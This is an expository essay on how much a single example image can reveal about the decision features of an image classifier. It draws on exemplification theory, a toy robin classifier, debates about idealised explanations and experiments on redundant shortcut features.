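# What a single example reveals about the features an image classifier uses

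## Image classifiers, decision features and kinds of explanation

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "robin", "fire engine" or "7". The most accurate ones are neural networks, which engineers train on labelled pictures rather than program by hand. Engineers can measure how often such a network is right and read every number inside it, but they often cannot tell what in a picture led to the label. Explainable AI is the research field that works on this problem. Its explanations of image classifiers are mostly pictures: a typical photograph of the class, a photograph with the important regions marked, or an image synthesised to get a very high score. How much can one such picture show about what led to a label?

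### From pixels to class scores

An image enters the network as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has red, green and blue values for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. The network passes these through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's output. In a convolutional network, the early layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At every position, the filter multiplies the values under it by its weights and adds up the products. One filter, for example, may produce a large number wherever dark meets light along a vertical edge. Later filters work on the output of earlier ones and respond to larger, more specific patterns. The network that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) studied in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* has five convolutional layers, then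 layers in which every unit takes input from all units in the previous layer, and finally 1,000 outputs, one for each class.

Those outputs are the class scores. Write $S_c(I)$ for the score of class $c$ on image $I$. The last step of the computation is a plain weighted sum. In the network that Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) examined in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, the second-to-last layer has 2,048 activations $\phi_1(I), \dots, \phi_{2048}(I)$, and

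$$S_c(I) = \sum_{j=1}^{2048} w_{cj}\,\phi_j(I) + b_c ,$$

where the weights $w_{cj}$ and the constant $b_c$ belong to the class. Everything hard to understand sits inside the $\phi_j$. The class with the highest score becomes the label.

Software usually converts the scores into numbers that add up to 1, using the softmax formula $P_c = \exp S_c / \sum_k \exp S_k$, and reports these as probabilities or "confidence". The choice between scores and probabilities can matter to an explanation, because a class's probability also depends on the other classes' scores. If three classes have scores of 5, 3 and 1, the first has a probability of about 0.87. If the second score rises to 5, the first class's probability drops to about 0.50, although its score has not changed. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw scores when they synthesised pictures of a class, because one can also raise a probability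 by lowering the other classes' scores.

Engineers do not choose the filters. They start from random weights, run labelled pictures through the network (1.2 million for Simonyan's), and after each batch shift all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error. This procedure favours whatever predicts the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, point out that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern. In one experiment, they took small photographs from a standard collection and made changes too slight for people to notice, chosen so that an ordinary network would put each picture in another class. They then relabelled every picture with that other class. To a person, the resulting collection looks mislabelled. A new network trained only on this collection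 nevertheless did well on ordinary test photographs with their correct labels. It had learned from patterns that people cannot see but that also help to classify normal pictures. A full list of the features a network uses may therefore include some that no one would think to write down.

### Decision features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that assigns a real number to each image. How furry the picture looks is a feature in this sense, and so is the brightness of its top left pixel. The narrower term *decision feature* means a property of images whose presence or absence changes the score that the classifier gives a class, at least in some images. Nearly every photograph of a robin shows feathers, but feathers are a decision feature for "robin" only if the score changes when they are missing.

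One can look for such properties at three levels, the lowest being pixels. If the score were a weighted sum of pixel values, the weights would show how much each pixel matters. Simonyan and colleagues begin with this case. In a deep network, however, the effect of a pixel depends on the other pixels. Moving the bird a little to the left changes thousands of pixel values but usually not the label.

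People describe pictures by their visible parts and properties, such as a beak, a red patch, stripes or a lawn in the background. A person can check whether such a description also fits another picture, which is hardly possible with a list of pixel values.

The remaining level lies inside the network. The activations of one layer are a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. A direction in that space can correspond to a property of images, and the further the point lies along it, the more of that property the network has detected. Neuhaus and colleagues relate such directions to the class score. For each class, they multiply the last-layer activations of all its training images by the class's weights, then use principal component analysis to find the directions along which the results vary most. The class score is then exactly a constant plus one contribution per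 direction. For "hummingbird", one of the leading directions tracked bird feeders. A feeder is visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images, and part of one in another 15%. The team then collected photographs from the web that show a feeder but no hummingbird, and four different classifiers labelled them "hummingbird". A decision feature like this one, which predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with the class, is a *shortcut*. People inspected the leading directions for all 1,000 classes and found 322 such features in 233 classes.

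More recently, researchers have often searched for directions with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses each set of activations as a combination of a few elements from a large learned dictionary. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) lists object parts, textures and attributes among the things recovered from vision models this way, and *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to a network that distinguishes aircraft types. The feeder is a convenient example because the patch of pixels, the named object and the direction in the activations all correspond to one another. In other cases, a direction may not match anything that has a name in any language, and a named part such as a beak may not have its own direction.

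### Explaining one image or a whole class

A *local explanation* answers the question "Why did the classifier label this photograph 'robin'?", while a *class-level explanation* answers "Why does it label images 'robin'?" and holds for images in general. The terms vary between papers. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) reserves "global" for explanations of an entire model and calls explanations of a class "semi-local", while much of the literature uses only "local" and "global".

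Local explanation began as a correction to the wide view. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, complained that the tools of the day could say which inputs mattered across a whole training set, but not which had mattered for the case at hand. (Decision trees were the exception they allowed.) Their remedy was the gradient. If $p(x)$ is the probability that a model gives to a class for input $x$, the explanation of its decision on a particular input $x_0$ is

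$$\eta(x_0) = \nabla p(x)\big|_{x=x_0},$$

which holds one number for each input variable. The size of the number is the strength of that variable's influence near $x_0$, and the sign shows whether a small increase would raise or lower the probability.

They had good evidence that an average over all examples can hide exceptions. One of their models predicted from chemical structure whether a compound causes mutations. An epoxide group generally raised the predicted risk across the test compounds. But for almost all steroids that contain one, the gradient for that feature was just below zero, and chemists had known since the 1980s that an epoxide group does not make steroids mutagenic.

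Another of their experiments is relevant to the reverse problem. It used a classic dataset of 150 iris flowers from three species, with four measurements per flower, and a classifier that separated *Iris versicolor* from the other two species, grouped as one class. The explanations placed *Iris setosa* in that class because its petals were smaller than those of *versicolor*, and *Iris virginica* because its petals were larger. Each explanation is correct for its own flower. But someone who saw only the explanation for a *virginica*, and concluded that large petals put a flower in this class, would wrongly expect the classifier to exclude every *setosa*. This problem can arise with only four measurements, and a photograph has over a hundred thousand.

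Baehrens and colleagues also applied their method to scans of handwritten twos and eights, 16 pixels square. There the gradient has one value per pixel, so it can be displayed as a picture of the strokes that one would have to add or erase to change the label. This is an early *saliency map*, which marks how much each pixel or region of one image mattered to the class score. Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to large networks that classify photographs. They computed the derivative of $S_c$ with respect to every pixel value, which takes one backward pass through the network. For each pixel, they displayed the largest magnitude among the three colour channels.

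The same paper describes a method that doesn't start from a photograph. It keeps the network's weights fixed, begins with a blank image, and changes the pixels step by step to maximise $S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert^2$. The second term is a penalty that stops the pixel values from growing without limit. The result is a *generated class image*, also known as a feature visualisation. It is meant to represent the class as a whole, whereas a saliency map applies to one photograph.

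The oldest method is to show a *real example*. A photograph from the training set, or a piece cut from one, can serve as a *prototype*, meaning a typical example of its class. Viewing it requires no special mathematics, and it is certainly the kind of picture the classifier was trained on. However, it also shows whatever else was in the scene, not just the features that make it typical.

### The robin classifier

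A made-up classifier whose rule is fully known makes it possible to check what each kind of explanation conveys. The class is "robin", a stock example in Mann (2024). *Understanding via exemplification in XAI* asks how examples can give people class-level understanding, a grasp of which features make a given classifier assign a class. Images here differ only in whether they show a watermark (W), a red breast (B), a thin beak (K), a garden feeder (G) and leaves (L). The classifier labels an image "robin" and gives it a score of 1 if it shows W, or if it shows B together with K or G. Otherwise the score is 0. Leaves have no effect on the score.

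| Property | Does it affect the score? | Image A | Image Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, watermark | yes | absent | present |
| B, red breast | yes | present | present |
| K, thin beak | yes | present | present |
| G, garden feeder | yes | absent | present |
| L, leaves | no | present | present |

W, B, K and G are decision features, though none of them affects the score of every image. Adding a feeder to a picture with only a red breast raises the score from 0 to 1, but adding it to a picture that already has the breast and beak does not change the score. L changes the score of no image, so it is an *inert feature* in any picture meant to show which features the classifier uses.

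The rule joins its alternatives with "or", and some alternatives combine features with "and": W, or (B and K), or (B and G). Researchers use the same form for real networks. *GLARE* (2026) describes an interface for questioning class-level explanations written in this form, with combinations of objects in place of the letters.

The two odd entries in the rule also have counterparts in practice. The feeder comes from the hummingbirds, though the real feeder was enough by itself and the toy one needs a red breast beside it. For the watermark, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, stamped random strings of seven characters onto 998 photographs from ImageNet, the public collection on which many image networks are trained. They then measured, in 20 networks, how well each class score by itself separated stamped pictures from clean ones. Latin letters mostly moved the scores of classes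 where one expects writing, such as "web site" or "book jacket". Chinese characters moved the score of "carton", as earlier work had found, and also those of "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". Up to 285 of the 1,000 classes in a single network were sensitive to them. Because the photographs still had their other contents, the study shows that a watermark shifts the scores, but not that it can produce the label unaided, as W does in the toy.

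Suppose someone who does not know the rule sees image A with its label, "robin". Image A shows a breast, a beak and some leaves, but no watermark or feeder, so they cannot see two of the four decision features. Image Z shows everything, but they could not tell from it that the watermark matters to the classifier and the leaves do not, or that the watermark would have been enough without the bird.

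A label alone reveals little about a classifier's rule. Five properties that are each present or absent make 32 kinds of image, and a rule is any way of sorting these into "robin" and "not robin", so there are $2^{32}$ possible rules, about 4.3 billion. Learning that Z is a "robin" eliminates half of them, and learning the same about A leaves roughly 1.1 billion. Most of these are rules that no reasonable training process would produce, and a person's expectations about birds narrow them further, though they help little with W. A saliency map or other explanation adds information to the label, but how much it can help a viewer identify the rule is an open question. Mann doubts that a single example can ever show all the features a modern network relies on, and would settle for the most influential ones.

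It is tempting to ask whether an explanation of A or Z is "complete", but the word has several technical meanings in this field. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, warn that their own use of it differs from the one in work on saliency maps. Four senses need separate names:

- *Additivity*: the importance values given to the parts of an image add up to its score minus the score of a baseline image, for instance a black one.
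- *Complete pixel set*: a smallest part of one image that is both sufficient and necessary for its label.
- *Prediction recovery*: how well someone could reproduce the classifier's outputs from the explanation alone.
- *Feature coverage*: the share of all decision features for a class that the explanation names.

The question about A and Z concerns feature coverage. An explanation of A that includes the breast and the beak, and correctly excludes the leaves, covers two of the four decision features.

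## How an example can stand for a class

The leaves and the red breast are equally visible in Image A, but only the breast belongs in an explanation of the image's label. So before counting the decision features that a picture shows, we need an account of what it takes for a picture to show a feature, beyond having it. Philosophers call showing a feature in this sense exemplification.

### Exemplification

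In *Languages of Art* (1968), Nelson Goodman treated exemplification as typical of artworks. Catherine Elgin has since argued that science depends on it as much as art does, and Mann applies the version of the theory in her book *True Enough* (2017) to image classifiers.

Elgin (2011), in *Making Manifest*, illustrates the idea with a tailor's swatch. A swatch of herringbone tweed exemplifies the herringbone pattern because it has the pattern and the tailor uses it to refer to the pattern. Both conditions are necessary. A piece of seersucker cannot exemplify herringbone, because it lacks the pattern. The tweed swatch is also square and frayed at the edges, but it does not normally exemplify these properties, because nobody in the shop uses it to refer to them. How noticeable a property is does not matter. During a safety inspection, the most obvious thing about a manufacturing process may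 be its noise, while the process exemplifies for the inspectors a vulnerability to sabotage that they can barely detect.

A swatch refers to its pattern, and so indirectly to every other piece of cloth with that pattern. In Elgin's terms, it *typifies* the set of things that share the exemplified property. People still have to work out which property is meant and how closely another thing must match it. When a naturalist points to a plant in the woods as an example of poison ivy, for instance, others may wonder whether the size of the leaves matters.

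Scientists and manufacturers reduce this uncertainty by removing whatever might distract. The distinctive blue of Cherenkov radiation is easier to pick out on a paint company's colour card than in a nuclear reactor. A scientist who wants to demonstrate the conductivity of water distils it first, because impurities might otherwise carry the current. Scientists also tend to agree beforehand on which aspects of an exemplar count. As Elgin notes, following Goodman, a doctor reads only the height, timing and regularity of the wave in an electrocardiogram, whereas in a drawing by Hokusai the thickness of a line and even the weave of the paper may be significant. No such agreement exists for a photograph that an explanation method selects for the class "robin", so the viewer cannot tell in advance whether the lighting, the background or the bird's posture counts.

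### Five conditions for a picture of a robin

Mann identifies five conditions that an image must meet to exemplify features of a class and to be of use to a viewer.

*Instantiation* means that the image has the features it exemplifies. We can declare that a pencil stands for a robin, but the pencil exemplifies a feature of robins only if it has that feature, such as the right shade of red. *Reference* connects the image with the class. A photograph of a robin in a birch tree can be an example of "robin" or of "birch", and the label usually determines which. *Typification* is the step from the image to all and only the images that share the exemplified features. *Selectivity* means that emphasizing some features makes others less prominent.

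*Interpretation* requires the viewer to recognise which features the image exemplifies and which images share them. These might be all the images that the classifier labels "robin", only typical ones, or a small minority. A picture seldom shows which of these is the case, so the viewer has to learn it from a description of the method that produced the picture.

For the first task, Mann adopts Elgin's division of features into three sorts. In a field guide's drawing of a robin, the caption's typeface is *inert* because it has nothing to do with robins. The arrows that point to the bird's distinctive marks are *scaffolding* because they help the reader find the important features but are not features of robins. The red breast is *exemplified*. In image Z, the leaves are inert, and a box drawn around the watermark would be scaffolding. Without the box, most people would probably assume the watermark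 was inert too.

*Stage setting* is anything that helps a viewer sort the features correctly, such as an arrow, a verbal hint, a contrasting picture of a similar species, or the removal of clutter. Mann distinguishes two kinds of example by how much stage setting they have. A *sample* leaves much of the sorting to the viewer, like a snapshot of an untypical bird surrounded by other species. An *exemplar* is chosen or designed so that the relevant features are hard to miss, like the drawing in a field guide. (Elgin uses "exemplar" for anything that exemplifies.) The ornithologist Roger Tory Peterson, whom Mann quotes, defended his painted guides on the same grounds: "a good drawing is really more instructive". The distinction is one of degree, and a clear enough photograph can be an exemplar.

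Mann's requirements for a good exemplar include a clear scope. If engineers trained a skin cancer classifier mostly on pictures of light skin, people who see its exemplar for "melanoma" may need to know that the picture reveals little about how the classifier treats darker skin. The exemplified features must also be relevant to the purpose at hand and intelligible, meaning that people can recognise them in new images.

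### Understanding a class as an ability

Mann is concerned with class-level understanding, which is about the classifier and not about birds. If the classifier labels watermarked pictures of buses "robin", someone who understands the class will expect that label. Mann links understanding to the ability to judge new and hypothetical cases. She draws on a widespread view that grasping how things depend on one another means being able to work out what would happen if they were different. She does not claim that this ability is all there is to understanding. It also comes in degrees, and for some purposes it is enough to judge typical cases correctly.

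This definition is useful because we can quantify it. Suppose a viewer sees one explained image, draws a conclusion about the robin classifier's rule, and then predicts the label for each of the 32 kinds of image.

| Explained image | Viewer's conclusion | Decision features covered | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with breast and beak marked | both are necessary | 2 of 4 | 18 of 32 |
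| Z, with all four decision features marked | all four are necessary | 4 of 4 | 12 of 32 |
| Z, with all four decision features marked | any one of them is enough | 4 of 4 | 24 of 32 |

The viewer of Z who assumes all four features are necessary has a complete list and still predicts worse than the viewer of A. Someone who answered "robin" every time would get 22 right. The exact figures depend on giving each kind of image equal weight, which no real collection of photographs would do. But they show that class-level understanding requires knowing how the features combine as well as feature coverage. Marks on a picture do not usually show that one feature or another would be enough.

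### Can one example show every decision feature?

Mann's reasons for doubting that one example can show every decision feature appear at different points in her paper, and one can arrange them as an argument:

1. An example can exemplify only features that it has.
2. Some decision features for a class exclude one another, such as grey, olive and brown upperparts.
3. An example that highlights some of its features sidelines others.
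4. A modern network uses more features than people can survey.
5. Therefore, no single example can show all the decision features for a class.

Premise 1 is part of the definition of exemplification, and it is enough to rule out image A, which lacks two of the four decision features. The premise holds for pictures shown without commentary, which is how most explanation methods present them. A possible objection comes from Elgin's claim that a thing can exemplify any property it has, at any level of generality. Image A satisfies the classifier's rule, so it has the property of "showing a watermark, or a red breast together with a beak or a feeder", and could in principle exemplify the entire rule. But nobody could work out the rule from the picture alone. Someone would have to state it in words, and the viewer would learn about watermarks from the words.

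Premise 2 is true of a single bird, whose back cannot be both grey all over and brown all over, but not of a single image, which can contain three birds. Mann suggests three separate examples for the three colours, but one could also paste them side by side in one image. Some properties of an entire picture do exclude each other. If a classifier accepted red breasts in very dark pictures and very bright ones, but not in ordinary light, no single image could show both conditions. The iris classifier also accepted features that exclude each other, since its class was for petals either smaller or larger than those of *versicolor*. The robin classifier has no such features, so image Z can contain everything.

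The force of premise 3 depends on how many decision features an example has. An example cannot emphasise all of its features at once, because emphasis requires a background, but it can emphasise all of its *decision* features if there are few of them. In Z, one can outline the watermark, breast, beak and feeder and leave the leaves unmarked. With forty decision features, the outlines would cover most of the picture and no longer show the reader where to look.

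Premise 4, on which the argument mostly depends, is an empirical claim about that number. Mann supports it only in general terms. She says that networks develop complex internal representations in training, that these let them exploit many image features, and that often even dozens of examples would not be enough to express them all. She mentions broad classes such as "animal" and "fruit" as cases where several exemplars might still fail. The claim seems plausible for large networks, but it needs evidence from particular classes. The same problem would affect a written list of the features, which would be no more useful than a picture if people cannot survey them all.

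Image A cannot show all the decision features, and neither can any other image that lacks one of them. The stronger claim, that no image could show them all, is true only if some features exclude each other or there are too many to mark. It is false of the robin classifier, because Z shows all of that classifier's decision features. It is probably true of a large network, and Mann sensibly calls it "likely". Where one example is too few, she advises using several.

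### Samples, exemplars and three objections

According to Mann, most existing methods explain with samples. Methods that present real members of a class show photographs that very probably contain the right features, but they give viewers little help in finding them, and people who know about birds will look at the beak rather than the watermark. Saliency maps give more guidance because they mark regions, but the same region has a colour, a texture and a shape, and properties like brightness or contrast have no region of their own. A saliency map also explains only one decision, so it is unclear which other images the explanation applies to. Anchors, a method that gives conditions under which a label will very probably hold, does better here. Generated class images come closest to exemplars, because they concern the class as a whole and contain few features to which the classifier does not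 respond. With few constraints, however, they look surreal and are hard to relate to real photographs, while stronger constraints make them look natural but bring irrelevant features back in. This ranking comes from conceptual analysis, not from tests with viewers, and it concerns only how easily people can read a picture, so a legible picture may still omit more decision features than a cluttered one.

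Mann considers three reasons to doubt that exemplars are achievable. One is that networks may respond to features people cannot understand. Adversarial examples, which are pictures altered imperceptibly to change the label a network gives them, seem to support this. Mann responds with evidence that networks and people differ less than these examples suggest. Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people correctly predicted a classifier's labels for adversarial images when they could choose from a short list. Other researchers have found units inside networks that correspond to "snow", "house" or "oven". Mann adds that if the features did turn out to be unintelligible, other explanations would probably fail too.

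The evidence shows that some features are intelligible, though it does not cover the invisible but useful patterns in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. Picking a label from a short list is also easier than identifying the feature responsible for it. A network most likely relies on some features that people can recognise and on others that they cannot. Mann's reply answers the worry that exemplars are impossible, but an exemplar could still show the recognisable features clearly and accurately while giving no sign that others exist.

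A different doubt comes from the philosopher Cameron Buckner, who argues that convolutional networks form abstract representations of their classes. They learn to ignore what he calls nuisance factors, such as size, pose, location and rotation. But any picture of a bird shows it at a particular size and in a particular pose. Mann grants that an abstract feature never occurs by itself, but replies that a picture can still exemplify it. A picture of a beak has to show it at some angle, but stage setting can lead the viewer to disregard the angle. Ornithologists teach people to recognise species this way.

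The reply is sound, and it agrees with Elgin's view that things can exemplify properties at any level of abstraction. But it requires whoever sets the stage to know which factors the classifier ignores. An ornithologist knows that a robin facing left is still a robin, but a network may have learned to disregard the angle only within a certain range, or not at all if nearly all its training pictures showed birds in profile. To see how far a beak can turn before the score drops, the viewer needs a series of pictures at different angles rather than a single one.

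The remaining objection is that one must already understand a class to make an exemplar of it. Peterson could paint the distinguishing marks of a species because he knew them. But Mann distinguishes examples that pass on existing understanding from examples that are a source of new understanding. Researchers have, for instance, generated an image for each of some 10,000 units in one network to find out what those units respond to, without needing to know the answer first. Elgin makes the same distinction with a mining inspector who samples the air in a shaft. The inspector does not know which gases the air contains, but if the sampling procedure is good, the proportions in the sample are a guide to those in the mine.

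That defence works for the features that the example shows. A procedure that alters an image until a class score rises will find features that raise the score. The comparison with the mine is weaker for features that the example leaves out. Even in the mine, as Elgin says, one has to ask whether the sample represents the whole mine or only the air at a certain depth. The image with the highest score is a single extreme case, and the procedure does not ensure that it reflects all the ways of earning a high score. Mann wants an exemplar to show the *most influential* features, but one needs an independent way to measure influence to know that it does. The objection fails against exemplars as such, but it has some force against the claim that an exemplar has captured the most influential features.

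### Does an explanation need to be complete?

If a single example usually explains a classifier only partially, its value depends on whether a partial explanation can still provide understanding. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) defends explanation methods by pointing out that scientists routinely work with simplified and even false models. Critics charge that these methods produce mere rationalisations, because they build a second, simpler model that computes a different function from the original classifier and sometimes gives different answers. The critics conclude that the second model cannot provide genuine understanding of the classifier. Fleisher agrees that the two models differ in these ways but rejects the conclusion.

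Fleisher's scientific comparison is the ideal gas law, which describes a gas as if its molecules did not interact. They do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature this makes almost no difference, and the law is simple enough to show how pressure, volume and temperature depend on each other. An *idealisation* is a false assumption that a scientist makes deliberately for such a purpose. Fleisher lists three benefits. Idealisations make a model simple enough to follow. They can also show what is unimportant, as when the gas law sets the effect of molecular interaction to zero. And they can isolate one pattern among many, even by ignoring other things that matter. For example, one model of food sharing among vampire bats assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, so that the long-term benefit of returning favours stands out.

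Fleisher's main example from AI is LIME, a method that makes small changes to one input, records how the classifier's output responds, and fits a linear equation to the results. For images, it can display the important regions and grey out the rest. The robin classifier shows how such an equation can be false and still informative. Take image A and delete its breast, beak and leaves in every combination. Ordinary least squares, without the weighting for similarity that LIME would add, gives

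$$\text{score} \approx -\tfrac14 + \tfrac12 B + \tfrac12 K + 0 \cdot L .$$

Every value this equation predicts is wrong. For example, it gives 0.75 instead of 1 when both the breast and beak are present. Yet it correctly shows that the leaves are irrelevant and that the breast and beak matter equally in this image. It also gives the right label for every altered version of A if any value above one half counts as "robin". This illustrates Fleisher's point that people can learn something true and useful about a classifier from a model that computes a different function.

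For the class as a whole, however, the equation gives the right label for only 18 of the 32 kinds of image, because deletions from A never test a watermark or a feeder. The same procedure on image Z gives

$$\text{score} \approx \tfrac{1}{16}\,(1 + 10\,W + 6\,B + 2\,K + 2\,G) ,$$

again with zero for the leaves. With the same cut-off of one half, this equation labels all 32 kinds correctly. So one image can sometimes be enough to recover the entire rule, provided that it contains every decision feature and that someone tests all combinations of them. A photograph divided into 50 regions, however, allows about $10^{15}$ combinations, and it will rarely contain every feature that matters to a class.

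Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks how to identify harmful simplifications. She compares the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This shifted the blame for the pollution from roads to farms, and the modellers later removed the assumption. The gas law also contains falsehoods, but they make no real difference to the result in the conditions where people use it. Under the minimalist theory of idealisation, which Sullivan borrows from the philosopher Michael Strevens, an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference.

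Sullivan proposes tests to check whether an explanation obeys the rule. Let $b$ be the original classifier and $e$ the explanation model. The *map* test requires $b(x) = e(x)$ for every input $x$. The *elimination* test considers one input at a time. Let $X$ be the set of the input's features and $I_e$ the set of those that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Deleting any of these supposedly irrelevant features must not change the decision, so $b(X - Y) = b(X)$ must hold for every subset $Y$ of $I_e$. Existing methods fail the map test. Sullivan cites a comparison in which the best one agreed with the original model in only about 85% of cases, and LIME often in fewer. She knew of no experiment that captured the elimination test, but she takes how easily people can manipulate these methods as a sign that they would not reliably pass it.

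The robin classifier shows why passing the elimination test is not enough. Suppose an explanation of image Z includes only the breast and beak, and treats the watermark, feeder and leaves as irrelevant. It passes, because the breast and beak suffice for the label "robin" even if any or all of the other three are deleted. An explanation that includes only the watermark also passes, although the two have no feature in common. A developer who saw only the first would have no reason to suspect that the classifier labels any watermarked picture "robin". The map test would reveal the problem, because it also covers images with a watermark and no bird. Sullivan suggests that a successful idealisation may need to pass both tests.

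Sullivan also observes that local explanations distort a general pattern to describe a particular case, whereas most scientific idealisations leave out particulars to reveal the general pattern. She suggests this may be a new practice of "hasty generalization" that still needs a justification. One remedy she considers is to use several explanation methods side by side, as chemists use two incompatible models of molecular bonds. Mann's proposal to show several examples of a class is similar. But someone must then decide how to weigh conflicting explanations, and too many can confuse people, so Sullivan expects the approach to suit engineers who audit a model better than ordinary users.

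Fleisher does not claim that current methods succeed. He acknowledges that they often disagree about which features matter, and says only that nothing rules out success in principle. His account of flagging also shows a disadvantage of using a single example. When physicists set molecular interaction to zero, competent readers recognise the assumption as false and know roughly when it will cause trouble, but a viewer cannot tell from image A that someone has left out a watermark. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, points out that explanations can deceive even when their makers do not intend it, and that incomplete information is one way they mislead. The broader dispute continues, most recently in Knoks and Raleigh's *Skepticism about Post-hoc Explainability and Idealized Models* (2025).

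An explanation therefore doesn't have to be complete, and what it can omit depends on how it will be used. If a birdwatcher submits only her own unmarked photographs, an explanation that names the breast, beak and feeder covers every feature that could affect her results. But for an engineer deciding whether the classifier is fit for release, the watermark is the most important of the four features.

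## Why a class has more decision features than one image shows

Experiments on trained networks support the claim that a class usually has several decision features, some of which can substitute for others. They don't establish Mann's stronger claim that a modern network uses more features for a class than people can survey.

### The multi-view model

A photograph of a car usually shows wheels, headlights and windows, and any one of these is enough to identify it as a car. Seen from the front, however, a car may show no wheels. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, built a mathematical model of such "multi-view" data to explain why averaging the outputs of several networks improves accuracy, even when the networks have the same design and training pictures and differ only in their random starting weights.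 On CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes, ten ResNet-34 networks each classified about 71.7% of the test pictures correctly, but their average classified 76.9% correctly. The networks were almost equally accurate and had all learned the training pictures perfectly, so they must have differed in which features they had learned.

The simplest version of the model has two classes, say "car" and "cat", with two features each. Of the car pictures, 80% show both wheels and headlights, 10% show only wheels, and 10% show only headlights. Each car picture also contains a faint trace of one cat feature; for example, a headlight may look slightly like a cat's eye.

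Depending on its starting weights, a network quickly learns either the wheels or the headlights, with equal probability. Suppose it learns the wheels. It can then classify 90% of the car pictures, and once it does so confidently, those pictures have almost no further effect on the weights. The other 10% are too few for it to learn the headlights, so it memorises each of them from accidental noise in the picture. It then scores 100% on the training pictures and about 90% on new ones. Ten networks together lack one of the two car features only if all ten learn the same one, which has a probability of about 0.2%. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a general version of this result for two-layer convolutional networks.

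A single network can learn the missing features if engineers train it to reproduce the averaged scores instead of the labels, a technique called knowledge distillation. For a car with a trace of a cat's eye, the averaged scores might be 2 for "car" and 0.1 for "cat". A network that has not learned to detect cats' eyes gives 2 and 0, so it must learn to detect them to match the average. On CIFAR-100, a single ResNet-34 trained this way reached 73.7%. This suggests that the network had the capacity to learn more features, but that ordinary training did not require it to learn them.

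Allen-Zhu and Li also looked for this structure in real networks. Heatmaps of the same car photographs showed that the ten ResNet-34s responded to different parts of the car. In another experiment, they trained new networks on only an eighth of a layer's 128 channels, each the output of one filter. The accuracy of single networks dropped from 78.5% to 74.9%, while that of the average of several barely changed, from 81.8% to 81.7%. Much of the information needed for the label was evidently present in many different channels. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) still calls the multi-view account a hypothesis, which is fair because the proof concerns artificial data and the heatmaps cover only a few cars.

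If the account is right, an explanation that marks the wheels may be correct for one network and wrong for another with the same design, training pictures and accuracy. But the model gives only limited support to Mann's premise, because with two features per class it predicts that each network learns just one. With more features per class, Allen-Zhu and Li expect a network to learn some subset. The model therefore explains why pictures offer more features than one network uses. To show that one network uses several at once, researchers need pictures whose features they control.

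### Features that cover for one another

When two features are each enough for a label, a classifier that uses both gives the same label when only one is present. If someone deletes the properties of image Z one at a time, the robin classifier's score never changes, because the bird is enough without the watermark, and the watermark is enough when any part of the bird is missing. They would wrongly conclude that all four decision features are as irrelevant as the leaves. The score drops only if they delete the watermark and the breast together, or the watermark, beak and feeder. On image A, which has fewer decision features, deleting one property at a time correctly identifies the breast and the beak.

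Redundancy is also easy to miss in a network with graded scores. Suppose wheels and headlights each add 5 to the score for "car", and the only other class has a score of 0. The probability of "car" is 0.99995 with both features, 0.993 with one, and 0.5 with neither. Deleting the wheels lowers the probability by less than one percentage point, but deleting the headlights afterwards lowers it by 49. Measuring the raw score instead would show the effect of the wheels, a drop from 10 to 5, but it would not help with a network that computes an "or" internally, as the robin classifier does.

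Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found a similar pattern in a real network. They made a dataset called UrbanCars by pasting a car and a second object onto a background. The network has to decide whether the car is a city type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In the training set, 95% of city cars have a city background, such as an alley, and 95% have a city object beside them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear just as often with country backgrounds, such as forest roads, and country objects, such as cows. A ResNet-50 trained on this dataset was right 97.6% of the time on test pictures with the same mix. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background didn't match the car, 11.2 points lower when only the object didn't, and 69.2 points lower when neither did, compared with the 26.5 points expected if the two effects added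 up. That left its accuracy at 28.4% when neither matched, worse than the 50% expected from guessing, although the car was in full view.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains such results with a linear model in which each feature has a fixed weight. The label is correct if the features that agree with the true class outweigh those that disagree. Suppose the car's shape has a weight of 1, and the background and object each have a weight of 2. The table gives the margin in favour of the correct label before and after engineers remove the object's influence.

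| Background | Object | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 5 | 3 |
| wrong | right | 1 | −1 |
| right | wrong | 1 | 3 |
| wrong | wrong | −3 | −1 |

Before the change, reversing either cue alone leaves the label correct, so anyone who tested one cue at a time and looked only at labels would find no shortcut. Alavi shows that an automatic search can stop too early for this reason if it is set to stop once no single edit changes a prediction.

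The table may also explain what happened when Li and colleagues tried to remove one shortcut at a time. In one experiment, they resampled the training pictures so that the object no longer predicted the type of car. A wrong object then did no harm, but the drop caused by a wrong background grew from 15.4 points to 60.2. They conclude that reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on others.

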